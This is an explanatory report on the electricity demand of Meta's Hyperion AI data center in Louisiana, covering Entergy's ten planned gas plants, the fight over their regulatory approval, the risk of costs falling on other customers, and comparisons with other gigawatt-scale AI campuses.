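# Meta's Hyperion data center and Entergy Louisiana: a case of AI's demand for electricity

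## What Meta has said about Hyperion's size, and what 5 gigawatts means

Hyperion is a data center campus for artificial intelligence that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is building in Richland Parish, in the rural northeast of Louisiana. (Parishes are Louisiana's counties.) About 20,000 people live in the parish, one of the poorest in the state, according to *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion* (Lake, 2026). Meta plans to house its largest cluster of AI training chips at Hyperion. Entergy Louisiana, a subsidiary of the New Orleans utility company Entergy, will supply the electricity and plans ten gas-fired power plants to do so. The Louisiana Public Service Commission (LPSC), an elected state body, must approve those plants, so a good part of how a computing plan leads to new power plants is on the public record.

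Meta made $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and it is spending heavily on computing. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li put the year's capital spending at $130 billion to $145 billion. Founder and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on the call that a substantial amount of the computing would go into training models. The rest would serve Meta's existing apps and advertising, new AI agents for consumers and businesses, and perhaps other companies that want to buy computing outright.

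Training and running AI models takes a great deal of power because both require a vast amount of arithmetic. A large model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train one, engineers feed it text and images in batches, and after each batch a program adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the model's predictions. Each adjustment takes a vast number of multiplications, and a training run repeats the process for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Running the finished model takes far less arithmetic per answer, but the chips must do it again for every answer. They turn practically all the electricity they draw into heat, and fans, pumps and chillers use more electricity to remove it. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws up to 700 watts. That year Zuckerberg told employees that he wanted a cluster of a million Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg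 feature summarized in Chowdhry's *Meta*. A million H100s alone would draw 700 megawatts (MW). Even before cooling, the processors, memory and network gear around them would take the total past 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, which is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

### From 2 gigawatts to 5

When Meta announced the Louisiana project in December 2024, it planned an investment of more than $10 billion and 4 million square feet of buildings. Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency, still lists both figures on its page *Meta Data Center in Louisiana*. The site covered 2,250 acres at the time, as Blum (2026) noted in *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*.

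Zuckerberg gave the 5 GW figure in a post on Threads, one of Meta's social networks, on 14 July 2025. New India Abroad carried the Reuters report of the post, and TweakTown quoted it at more length. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was building several clusters of more than a gigawatt. The first, Prometheus, would start up in 2026, and Hyperion "will be able to scale up to 5GW over several years". He repeated the sentence almost word for word to investors on 30 July, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). The figure describes how large the site could become. Zuckerberg did not give a year by which it would reach that size or promise that it would. At the time, a Meta spokesperson gave the news site TechCrunch a nearer target of 2 GW by 2030, with growth after that, according to ETCentric's *Meta Power Play Includes Data Centers of Up to 5 Gigawatts*.

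Zuckerberg has also said that Hyperion would cover an area equal to a significant part of Manhattan. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI computing, traced the cleared land on satellite images and got an area of 11 square kilometers, a little under a fifth of Manhattan's.

By February 2026 Meta had bought another 1,400 acres. That month Fortune (2026) quoted Zuckerberg on Meta's company-wide plans, which had grown to "tens of gigawatts this decade, and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time". In March Meta and Entergy announced an agreement for seven gas plants on top of the original three. On 13 July 2026 Meta officially announced that it would expand Hyperion from an initial 2 GW to 5 GW of "compute capacity" and spend more than $50 billion, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Meta expands colossal Hyperion AI supercluster plans to 5GW*. The floor area would grow to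 nearly 10 million square feet, according to the state's release that week, Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

What Zuckerberg described in 2025 as a possibility had become a plan with a budget a year later, but it still has no firm date. The state's release gives no date for reaching 5 GW, and the only year in the press coverage is 2036, which 李's *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*, on a Chinese financial site, gives for full completion. Meta also has not shown how it arrived at its electricity needs. In early July 2026 an administrative law judge ordered the company to give the groups opposing the new gas plants the analyses behind its projections of load, investment and jobs. Meta challenged the order, arguing that the LPSC did not need the information to decide on the plants, as Biz New Orleans' *Meta Plan for 7 More Power Plants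 Draws Scrutiny* reported in August.

### What stands, what Meta has signed, and what is still open

No AI chips are running at Hyperion. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on 27 November 2026, lists the site's current computing and power as zero. Contractors began clearing land in December 2024 and were working on foundations by October 2025. A satellite image from 19 September 2026 shows nine buildings. Three are complete, with nearly all their cooling equipment in place. Three more have finished or almost finished roofs, two are under construction, and the ninth is an outline on the ground. About 3,700 people were working on the site a year into construction, according to Digital Watch's *Louisiana AI hub takes shape as Meta marks progress*. The state expects a peak of 7,500 workers for the expanded campus.

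Meta made its firmest financial commitment in October 2025, when it formed a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% and Meta 20%, and each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs. According to Meta (2025), that sum covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure, but not chips. Meta will rent the finished campus from the venture on leases with an initial term of four years and options to extend, so it can leave long before the buildings reach the end of their life. If it lets a lease lapse in the first 16 years of operation, it may owe the venture a capped payment that depends on what the campus is then worth.

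The funding for the expansion is less clear. SiliconANGLE's *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what part, if any, Blue Owl would play in it. The chips are the least settled. Li told investors in July 2026 that Meta was focusing its current plans on capacity for 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and later, it was "laying down data center and network foundations to accommodate future server decisions". Epoch AI expects Hyperion's first large block of power at the end of 2028, so most of the campus's chips would depend on those later decisions. Meta could finish the buildings, connect them to the grid, and then install chips faster or slower depending on demand for AI.

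### What the gigawatts measure

A gigawatt is a rate of electricity use. It measures computing only indirectly, and a data center has two such rates that people quote, often without saying which. *IT power* is the maximum draw of the computing equipment alone. *Facility power* is the maximum draw of the whole site, with cooling, lighting and electrical losses included. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them in two formulas:

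- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Server power per chip includes each chip's share of the ordinary processors, memory and networking in its server. The factor of 1.14 allows for computing equipment outside the AI servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total power divided by the power its computing equipment uses. Companies usually publish an average over a period (Google's was 1.09 in 2025). *Peak PUE* instead divides the maximum total power by the maximum computing power. It tends to be somewhat higher than the average because cooling uses the most power on hot summer days, and it is the figure needed to size a power supply. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

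Chips also differ in speed, so a count of chips says little about computing capacity. Analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e):

- H100e = total operations per second ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, the format that most frontier training runs use, as far as Epoch AI knows. A chip with twice that speed counts as two H100s.

Epoch AI projects that Hyperion will have 1,117 MW of IT power and 2.84 million H100e at the end of 2028, and 2,064 MW and 5.24 million H100e a year later, by which time it puts the capital cost at $78.2 billion. The projection covers only the first phase. It counts the nine buildings now visible and takes both dates from Entergy's schedule for the first three gas plants, and it excludes the seven later plants and the extra 6 million square feet. It should therefore be compared with Meta's earlier target of 2 GW by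 2030, which it closely matches. Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

Dividing these figures gives about 2,540 H100e per megawatt of IT power and about $38 billion per gigawatt. The first rate equals about 390 watts per H100-equivalent, while an actual H100 can draw 700 watts, not counting its share of the server's other power use. Epoch AI evidently expects Meta to install newer chips that do roughly three times as much work per watt as the H100.

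Meta's 5 GW probably refers to IT power rather than the whole facility's maximum load. "Compute capacity" could mean either, and in 2025 ETCentric took the gigawatts to be the maximum load. But the state's release, which quotes Meta and Entergy executives and lists a Meta press contact, gives the figure as "5 gigawatts of IT capacity". The floor area also supports this reading. If the original 4 million square feet hold about 2,064 MW of IT power, as Epoch AI projects, nearly 10 million square feet at the same density would hold about 5.1 GW. This check is crude, since later buildings may pack their equipment more tightly, but such a close match would be an odd coincidence if the 5 GW included cooling.

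The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* divides the power differently, giving 5 GW for computing and a further 2.5 GW for cooling and other support. This would mean a peak PUE of 1.5, far worse than large cloud companies usually achieve. The total of 7.5 GW equals the generating capacity of the ten gas plants, so the article may have reported that capacity as the campus's demand by mistake.

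### Chips, dollars and yearly energy

If the 5 GW refers to IT power, it is enough for 12.7 million H100e (5,000 MW at 2,540 H100e per MW), at a cost of $190 billion ($38 billion per GW). If it refers to the whole facility's power, dividing by the peak PUE of 1.2 leaves 4.17 GW for computing equipment, enough for about 10.6 million H100e at a cost of $158 billion. The table compares both estimates with the first phase. It uses Epoch AI's split of the cost per gigawatt of IT power, with $12 billion for construction and $26 billion for servers and networks.

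| | First phase, end of 2029 | 5 GW as IT power | 5 GW as facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 2.06 GW | 5 GW | 4.17 GW |
| Facility power at peak PUE of 1.2 | 2.5 GW | 6 GW | 5 GW |
| Computing capacity | 5.24 million H100e | 12.7 million H100e | 10.6 million H100e |
| Total cost | $78 billion | $190 billion | $158 billion |
| Construction only | $25 billion | $60 billion | $50 billion |
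| Energy per year at 60–80% average load | 13–17 TWh | 32–42 TWh | 26–35 TWh |

The chip counts are more likely too low than too high. They apply Epoch AI's projected chip efficiency for 2028 and 2029 to the whole campus, but if Meta is still filling buildings in the 2030s, it will presumably buy more efficient chips.

Meta's budget of "more than $50 billion" is less than a third of the full cost on either reading, but close to the cost of construction alone. This seems to be because the budget leaves out the chips, as Bloomberg reported and SiliconANGLE repeated. Other Meta figures show similar construction costs per gigawatt. The $27 billion Blue Owl venture comes to about $13 billion per gigawatt of first-phase IT power, and Meta put the buildings and infrastructure for its 1 GW campus in El Paso, Texas, at about $14 billion. By this measure, the original $10 billion was too little to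 build a 2 GW campus, even without chips. Part of the fivefold increase in cost therefore reflects a low first figure, since the planned power grew only two and a half times.

Press estimates that include chips are higher. The Next Web reported more than $200 billion in May 2026, which is close to the $190 billion of the IT reading. Two months later, Bloomberg put the campus at $250 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt, including processors and certain related items. The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Louisiana AI Data Center to More Than $50 Billion* pointed out that Meta has not confirmed that number. Epoch AI's method counts the capital that a data center needs when it starts up, so replacement chips in later years could account for some of the gap, as could more expensive servers. Including the chips changes the total about fourfold, so any price quoted for Hyperion needs to specify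 whether it covers them.

Drawing 5 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year would use 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh; one terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Data centers average less than their maximum draw because some chips are idle or fail and the cooling seldom runs at full power. Meta has published no load profile for Hyperion, so the table assumes an average load of 60–80% of the maximum. For a maximum draw of 5 GW, that comes to 26 to 35 TWh a year, about as much as 2.5 to 3.3 million average American households use. If the 5 GW is IT power, which seems more likely, the campus would draw up to 6 GW from the grid and use 32 to 42 TWh a year.

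## How the data center's demand became ten gas plants

Meta signs contracts for Hyperion's electricity with Entergy Louisiana, which works out what gas plants it needs, asks the LPSC for permission, and then builds and owns them. What it needs depends on a forecast of the campus's demand, which Meta supplied for the seven newest plants. Burgess (2026), an energy consultant, described the process in testimony to the LPSC for two groups opposing the plants, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Meta provided the campus's maximum demand and its load factor, which is average demand as a share of the maximum. Forecast demand starts with power for construction and equipment testing, and climbs to the full contracted level in September 2031. Entergy Louisiana added the reserve capacity required by MISO, the regional grid operator, and drew up a list of plants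 to meet the total.

Entergy has a strong incentive to accept a large forecast. It faces little competition, and the LPSC sets its rates to cover its costs plus a return on the money it has invested in plants and power lines. Entergy therefore makes more profit when it builds more (Saul, 2026, *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion*). In April 2026 it raised its four-year capital spending plan from $43 billion to $57 billion, mainly for Meta's plants. Its shares had risen 7% in March on the day it announced the second agreement, according to Blum. The LPSC is supposed to check this incentive, since it can refuse plants that customers do not need.

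### The first three plants

Entergy Louisiana applied for the first three plants on 30 October 2024, five weeks before Meta announced the data center. Each is a 754 MW combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the waste heat to make steam for a second. Together they would have a capacity of 2,262 MW and cost $3.2 billion, and S&P Global (2024) reported that they should open in 2028 and 2029. Entergy's chief executive, Drew Marsh, said at the time that data center companies care about "speed to market", and that a single company able to provide plants, lines and retail service could move very fast.

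Entergy Louisiana would normally have had to seek competing bids before building its own plants. One of its vice presidents told the commissioners that it skipped that step because it "needed to move fast" to get Meta (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025). It also asked for a vote in August 2025 instead of October. In August, it filed a settlement it had reached with the LPSC's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association (Entergy Louisiana, 2025). A coalition of about 28 industrial companies, including ExxonMobil and Dow, opposed the plan because it would raise Entergy's load in the state by roughly 30% and put other customers at financial risk. The commissioners approved the settlement 4–1 on 20 August 2025.

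### Seven more

On 27 March 2026 Entergy announced an agreement for seven more plants of the same size. Its application also covers three battery sites and about 240 miles of high-voltage lines, and Meta agreed to help fund up to 2,500 MW of renewable power. Meta had not yet formally committed to the larger campus. In Entergy's announcement, a Meta vice president called the filing "one of several factors needed to move an expansion of this project forward". Meta announced the expansion in July, almost four months after the application.

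| Plants | Capacity | Planned opening | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three (approved) | 2,262 MW | 2028–2029 | $3.2 billion |
| Richland 1 and 2 | 1,508 MW | March 2030 | $3.5 billion |
| Richland 3 and 4 | 1,508 MW | October 2030 | $3.6 billion |
| Pointe Coupee 1 and 2 | 1,508 MW | December 2030 | $5.8 billion for all three Pointe Coupee plants |
| Pointe Coupee 3 | 754 MW | June 2031 | (included above) |
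| All ten | 7,540 MW | | $16.1 billion |

Six of the ten plants will be near the campus and the other four farther south, in St. Charles and Pointe Coupee parishes, according to Gallinaro (2026), in *Entergy*. All ten will feed the grid that also serves Entergy's other customers.

The second application is the first to use a fast-track rule, the Lightning Initiative or Lightning Directive, which the LPSC adopted on 17 December 2025. The rule lets the commission waive competitive bidding if the application meets several conditions. The customer must have signed a contract of at least 15 years with an option to renew, and must want power within five years. Without the new capacity, the utility must be short of the power needed to serve the customer, and the contract's fixed payments must cover at least half the new capacity's fixed costs. Burgess argued that the seven plants do not all meet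 the test, because only the first is urgent. He advised the LPSC to approve Richland 1 and 2 now and put the other five through competitive bidding. Entergy Louisiana replied that splitting the case would be inefficient and cause needless delay.

The LPSC plans to vote on 16 December 2026. On 9 November landowners and community advocates sued over the fast-track rule (WBRZ, *Lawsuit challenges Landry-backed 'lightning' speed approval for data center power projects*, 2026). By 2 December opponents had also asked a judge to stop the vote (Hawkins, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*, 2026). They argue that the commission adopted the rule without telling the public. A ruling against the rule might not end the application, because Entergy Louisiana has also asked for an exemption from bidding as a fallback.

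By November, Entergy had signed firm pipeline contracts for enough gas to run ten new combined-cycle plants in Louisiana (Martucci, 2026, *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales*). A pipeline company is also seeking federal approval for a 13-mile line in Richland Parish to serve the new plants (Singerman, 2026, *Data centers’ AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans*).

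### What the plants will cost

In March Blum put the cost of all ten plants at nearly $11 billion, while Entergy Louisiana's application gives $12.9 billion for the seven new ones alone. Blum named no source for the lower figure. It may simply extend the price of the first round, since ten plants at the price of the first three would cost $10.7 billion. The application is the better guide, and adding the first round's $3.2 billion brings the total to about $16.1 billion. (Burgess also used a figure of $16 billion, but for the second round alone, with batteries and transmission lines included.)

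Gas plants became much more expensive between the two rounds. The first three were to cost about $1,400 per kilowatt of capacity and the next seven about $2,450, an increase of more than 70%. The first round is also over budget. According to a May 2026 monitoring report that Burgess cited, the projected cost of its plants and transmission had risen by $465 million, or 11.7%, from $3.96 billion to $4.42 billion. In the second round, five of the seven plants still have only rough, early-stage estimates, and Entergy Louisiana has set aside about 5% of the total for contingencies.

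### Why 7.5 gigawatts of plants for a 5-gigawatt campus

The ten plants could produce about 2.5 GW more than the 5 GW in Meta's announcements. The maximum demand in Meta's contract would explain the gap, but it is confidential, so what follows is inference.

Cooling probably accounts for part of the difference, since it would bring the campus's draw to about 6 GW if the 5 GW is IT power. In the first round, Meta told the LPSC that it might need 2.2 GW in total for what it now calls an initial 2 GW of computing. The same ratio would give a slightly lower figure of 5.5 GW for the full campus. In *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), the energy research group IEEFA expects the campus to draw about four times New Orleans' peak demand. That peak is about 1,200 MW, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026), so the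 campus would draw about 4.8 GW. This fits better with 5 GW being the whole facility's power, though "about four times" is too imprecise to settle whether it is.

These estimates leave between 1.5 and 2.7 GW of capacity to spare, and Entergy needs much of that for when gas plants break down or close for maintenance. Most utilities schedule maintenance for the mild months when demand is low, but a data center's demand doesn't drop in those months. Marsh has said that a gigawatt-size data center runs at 90% utilization, well above the 60–80% assumed in the table of yearly energy above. With one of the ten plants closed for maintenance and another broken down, the remaining eight could produce 6,032 MW, almost exactly the 6 GW that the campus would draw on the higher estimate.

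Some of the capacity may also be for other customers. Entergy Louisiana's model shows a surplus after 2031, according to Burgess, and the company counts it as a benefit because it could sell the surplus or put off building other plants. In the first round the margin was much smaller, with 2,262 MW of new plants for a customer expecting to need 2,200 MW, so Entergy must have been counting on the rest of its system for backup. Treating the ten plants' total capacity of 7.5 GW as Hyperion's demand therefore probably overstates it by a quarter or more.

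### Power before the new plants open

Until the first gas plants open in 2028 or 2029, the site must draw its power from Entergy's existing grid. Construction needs fairly little power, but meeting demand will be harder once Meta starts installing chips. Demand will climb to its full level by September 2031, and the last of the ten plants is due only three months earlier. Burgess noted that Entergy Louisiana's analysis includes a shortfall during this period, with Meta's load exceeding the firm capacity available to serve it. A delay to any of the later plants would worsen the shortfall or force Meta to fill the buildings more slowly.

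Entergy Louisiana wants to buy the 21-year-old Cottonwood gas plant in Texas for $1.8 billion. The plant would provide about 1,263 MW, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *RFP 25-18*. Whether the purchase is for Meta is in dispute. Axios reported that Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission, concluded in a July report that Entergy Louisiana needs the extra power only to bridge the gap until Meta's plants are running, and that the purchase could raise an average customer's bill by $8 or more. Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, Phillip May, said that the need for power was well established before Meta expressed interest and that "no single customer" was behind the purchase. Meta called the report "inaccurate speculation".

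Both accounts could be partly true. Entergy may have wanted the plant anyway, but a load of several gigawatts arriving before the plants meant to serve it would still make the purchase more necessary. The purchase is not certain, and in July an analyst called it "increasingly in doubt" (Walton, 2026, *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*). On 7 December Entergy and Meta proposed that Meta pay nearly $331 million toward the cost, about 18% of the price (WBRZ, 2026, *Why Meta is agreeing to pay $331M to help Entergy*). The offer does not prove Sisung right, but it ties Meta to a plant that the company had said was not for Meta.

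### How firm the demand is

The public cannot check the forecast behind the seven plants. On 12 August the commissioners voted 3–1 to overturn the July order for Meta to disclose its analyses, refusing to make the information on jobs and power demand available through subpoenas (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*).

Entergy Louisiana has not tested the forecast against lower demand either. When opponents asked at what level of load the deal would start to cost other customers money, the company answered that it had not done that analysis and remained confident in Meta's figures. Burgess accepted Meta's forecast as a reasonable starting point but objected that Entergy had planned for nothing else, although chips could become more efficient or Meta's business plans could change within 20 years. More efficient chips need not reduce demand, since Meta could install more of them. A change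 in Meta's plans is hard to dismiss, because its finance chief has told investors that the company has yet to decide on its servers for 2028 and later.

The main protection for other customers is that Meta has to pay even if it does not use the power. The first contract runs for 15 years and includes a minimum bill that, according to the LPSC staff's consultants, covers the full cost of the three plants. Meta owes a fee if it ends the contract early, but the fee does not cover the project's full costs because the staff and Entergy could not get Meta to agree to that. The second contract is stronger. It runs for 20 years, requires three years' notice if Meta does not intend to renew, and includes an early exit fee meant to pay off all unrecovered costs.

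Meta can give up its leases on the buildings after four years, while the gas plants should last 30, as opponents often point out. The leases are separate from Meta's contracts for electricity, so giving one up should not by itself cancel the minimum bills. The risk is that the company that owes those bills might be unable to pay them. Meta signed the first contract through a subsidiary, Laidley LLC, and Entergy has said that the parent company guarantees it. Earthjustice, a legal group representing the opponents, argues that the guarantee may no longer hold, because the financing deal with Blue Owl placed Laidley under a new company with no assets of its own. In February 2026 the LPSC declined to investigate the deal, a decision Earthjustice criticized in *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. The guarantee's terms are not public, so it is hard to tell whether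 it still holds.

The clearer danger comes when the contracts end. The first contract covers half of the plants' expected life. If Meta does not renew it, other customers could face stranded costs, meaning payments for plants whose intended customer has gone. Kunkel (2025), in *IEEFA submits testimony to Louisiana Public Service Commission*, put the possible extra costs of the first round at hundreds of millions of dollars and perhaps billions. For the second round, Entergy Louisiana wants to spread the cost of the four Richland plants over 20 years and that of the three Pointe Coupee plants over 32. With equal annual payments, roughly $2.2 billion of the $5.8 billion for Pointe Coupee (12/32) would remain after 20 years. More would remain if the contract ended in 2048, as Burgess's testimony implies, because the plants would have run for only 17 or 18 years. Burgess wants the LPSC to cap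 what other customers could owe after that date at $2 billion. Entergy could still use the plants for other customers or sell their power, but their value would depend on demand across the region, which might be weak for the same reasons that Meta had left.

Entergy expects its other customers to benefit by $2.65 billion over 20 years, with $650 million coming from the first agreement and about $2 billion from the second. According to Burgess, the second figure is the difference between $30.4 billion in benefits and $28.5 billion in costs, a margin of about 6.5%, and it assumes that Meta renews its contract. If Meta leaves after 20 years, the benefit falls to $991 million, or 3.5% of the costs. This is the source of the widely reported claim that a 3.5% deviation would wipe out the benefits.

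The 3.5% margin is much smaller than the first round's 11.7% overrun, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the second contract passes reasonable construction overruns on to Meta. The final adjustment, however, would come only around 2035. A shortfall in demand is more worrying. Burgess found that the expected benefits would drop significantly if Meta paid only its minimum charges. Those charges also exclude fuel and the fixed fees for reserving space on gas pipelines, so if Meta used less power than planned, other customers would pay a larger share of the pipeline fees.

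Entergy and Meta deny that other customers will pay. "The rates will not go up because of Meta," Entergy vice president Laura Beauchamp said in August, as Gallinaro reported. Meta told Axios that it "pays its own way" for power and new infrastructure. The contracts largely support them while they last. The contracts also explain why the plants could be built even if the forecast is too high. Entergy needs Meta's payments to recover its costs, and those payments depend much less than the forecast does on how many chips Meta eventually runs.

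## Hyperion beside other gigawatt-scale AI campuses

Hyperion's first gas plants are due at the end of 2028. Other companies, and Meta in Ohio, already run AI campuses that draw several hundred megawatts or more, and they got electricity sooner by other means. The table compares Hyperion with six other campuses, two of which are or may be Meta's. Power figures are for IT power, which excludes cooling. They come from Epoch AI's site pages, except the current figures for Colossus 2 and Prometheus, which come from its newer overview dated 30 November 2026.

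| Campus | Owner of the chips; users | Running now | Projected peak | Source of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion, Louisiana (first phase) | Meta; Meta | Nothing | 2,064 MW, 5.24 million H100e, end of 2029 | New gas plants built by Entergy Louisiana |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI; SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW, 1.48 million H100e | 1,531 MW, 1.82 million H100e, early 2027 | Gas turbines and batteries nearby |
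| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon; Anthropic | 1,037 MW, 0.82 million H100e | 1,925 MW, 1.75 million H100e, early 2028 | Probably the grid |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle; OpenAI | 824 MW, 1.02 million H100e | Already at its peak | On-site gas plant and the grid |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta; Meta | 676 MW, 0.77 million H100e | 1,022 MW, 1.16 million H100e, mid-2028 | On-site gas plants and the grid |
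| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft; probably Microsoft and OpenAI | 369 MW, 0.45 million H100e | 2,263 MW, 4.53 million H100e, mid-2028 | The grid |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Possibly Meta; possibly Meta | Nothing | 1,133 MW, 2.25 million H100e, late 2027 | The grid |

Some of the "running now" figures are estimates. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* assumes that the last two started operating around 1 November, because an earlier building took seven months to get from a similar stage to operation. New Carlisle's power source is also inferred, because Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* mentions backup generators but no power plant on the site.

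The amount of computing a campus gets from each watt depends on its chips. New Carlisle has 83% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 55% of its computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computing per watt than Colossus 2's Nvidia chips. Hyperion's first phase would need about 1.7 times the power that Colossus 2 has now, but with newer chips it should have three and a half times the computing capacity.

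### New plants from a utility

Hyperion's first two power plants should open a little over four years after Entergy Louisiana applied to build them. Getting power this way depends on a state commission's approval and on the utility keeping a large construction program on schedule, but it can give Meta far more power than any company in the table has generated on its own site.

So far, Hyperion's buildings are well ahead of the gas plants that will power them. Epoch AI normally assumes that a data center building starts running 150 days after its roof is complete, if it has power and cooling. Hyperion's first two buildings had roofs by April 2026, and their cooling was almost ready in September. With enough electricity, they could probably have started around the end of 2026. The wait for the gas plants therefore delays Meta by about two years, unless Entergy can supply some of the buildings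 from its existing grid in the meantime.

### Generation on the site

A company can avoid much of this wait by putting gas turbines beside its data center. It still needs turbines, a gas supply and an air-quality permit, but it does not have to wait for a utility to build a plant or strengthen the grid.

Meta chose this route for part of Prometheus, which combines ordinary data center buildings, rented space and weatherproof tents in New Albany, Ohio. In October 2025, only the outlines of turbines were visible at the site of one gas plant, Socrates South. All ten turbines were in place by March 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* found from infrared drone video that about 139 MW of the plant's 200 MW was operating by the end of August, and that hot air was coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents beside it.

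Even so, Meta put up tents faster than the plants could power them. In August another 12 tents farther north looked complete, but the turbines at Socrates North, the plant meant to supply them, were not running. Epoch AI estimates that six of the 12 got power around the end of November. The other six depend on a third plant, Socrates the Younger, which is not due until the third quarter of 2028. Six finished tents may therefore sit idle for almost two years, much like the buildings at Hyperion.

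SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (formerly xAI), moved faster at Colossus 2. Contractors began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025, and the first 239 MW was running by October. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that the company put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts the generating capacity there at about 1,300 MW. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, xAI may have installed many gas turbines before it had permits for them.

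Most companies treat on-site power plants as a stopgap because grid power is more reliable and usually cheaper. xAI's first Memphis data center could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of turbines. It planned to keep them for emergencies once the grid connection was ready, according to *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026).

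### Connection to an existing grid

The third option is to find a place where the grid already has room. QTS, a data center developer, did this in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. A manager at the local utility, Alliant Energy, told The Gazette that data centers had come to the city because of its strong transmission lines, owned by ITC Midwest, and a site that the city and the utility had already certified for development. Contractors began clearing land in January 2025. By October 2026 the first three buildings looked complete from outside, and Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* projects that they will start at the end of December with 448 MW, just under two years after work began.

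The rest of the campus may be harder to supply. A QTS shell company asked for 616 MW, which matches the first phase, but both phases would need more than twice that. QTS may have to help pay for new power plants after all. Its co-chief executive, Tag Greason, said in April 2026 that the company could "invest in generation" with Alliant, according to Corridor Business Journal's *QTS data center project will put Cedar Rapids on ‘cutting edge’*.

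Few places have hundreds of megawatts to spare. Before connecting a large customer, engineers simulate the grid at peak demand to find the lines and transformers that would overload, which the utility then has to upgrade. Requests to connect have piled up, many for projects that nobody will build. In October 2025, data centers were seeking 143.5 GW from the main Texas grid, whose record demand is 85.9 GW. Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center* puts the usual wait for a connection at four years or more, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. Hyperion's four-year wait is therefore longer than those of the leading AI campuses, but no longer than a new customer can generally expect.

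Abilene combines the two faster routes. A 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and later expanded, was enough for the first two buildings. Contractors added an on-site gas plant and a second substation (1 GW), which looked complete in July 2026.

### From cleared land to 1 gigawatt

Epoch AI measures build times from the first visible land clearing to the date when a campus reaches 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling. In November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) reported build times of 1 to 3.6 years, though most of the 1 GW dates were still forecasts. We can check this range against the newer site pages by converting IT power to facility power. The table below uses Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW of facility power per building for Abilene and a peak PUE of 1.2 elsewhere.

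| Campus | Land clearing | First computing | 1 GW of facility power | Clearing to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | June 2026 | 1.3 years |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | March 2026 | 2.1 years |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 2.4 years |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | January 2025 | End of 2026 (forecast) | November 2027 (forecast) | 2.8 years |
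| Hyperion | December 2024 | End of 2028 (forecast) | End of 2028 (forecast) | 4.0 years |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | May 2028 (forecast) | 4.8 years |

These dates are approximate. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected its operating start dates to be accurate to within six months 80% of the time. Fairwater Wisconsin's place in the table also depends on the PUE used in the conversion. At a peak PUE of 1.4, it would pass 1 GW in February 2027, when its second building is due. Microsoft paused work on the site's second phase in January 2025, so the 4.8 years were not all spent building.

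Hyperion's four years would fall outside the range that Epoch AI gave in 2025. Most of the other campuses start with one or a few buildings and grow over a year or more as power and chips arrive. Epoch AI's projection instead shows Hyperion passing 1 GW in a single step, because two large plants open at about the same time, though the real increase will surely be more gradual.

All five campuses that Epoch AI expected to pass 1 GW in 2026 were late or fell short. New Carlisle was about two months behind the forecast, and Colossus 2 and Abilene were about four months behind. Prometheus was expected to pass 1 GW in May 2026, and in January GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) still repeated a forecast of more than 1,360 MW by the end of the year. Prometheus now has 800 to 950 MW of facility power, depending on the PUE. Microsoft's campus near Atlanta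 had been a borderline case. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now gives its final size as 636 MW of IT power, too little to reach 1 GW.

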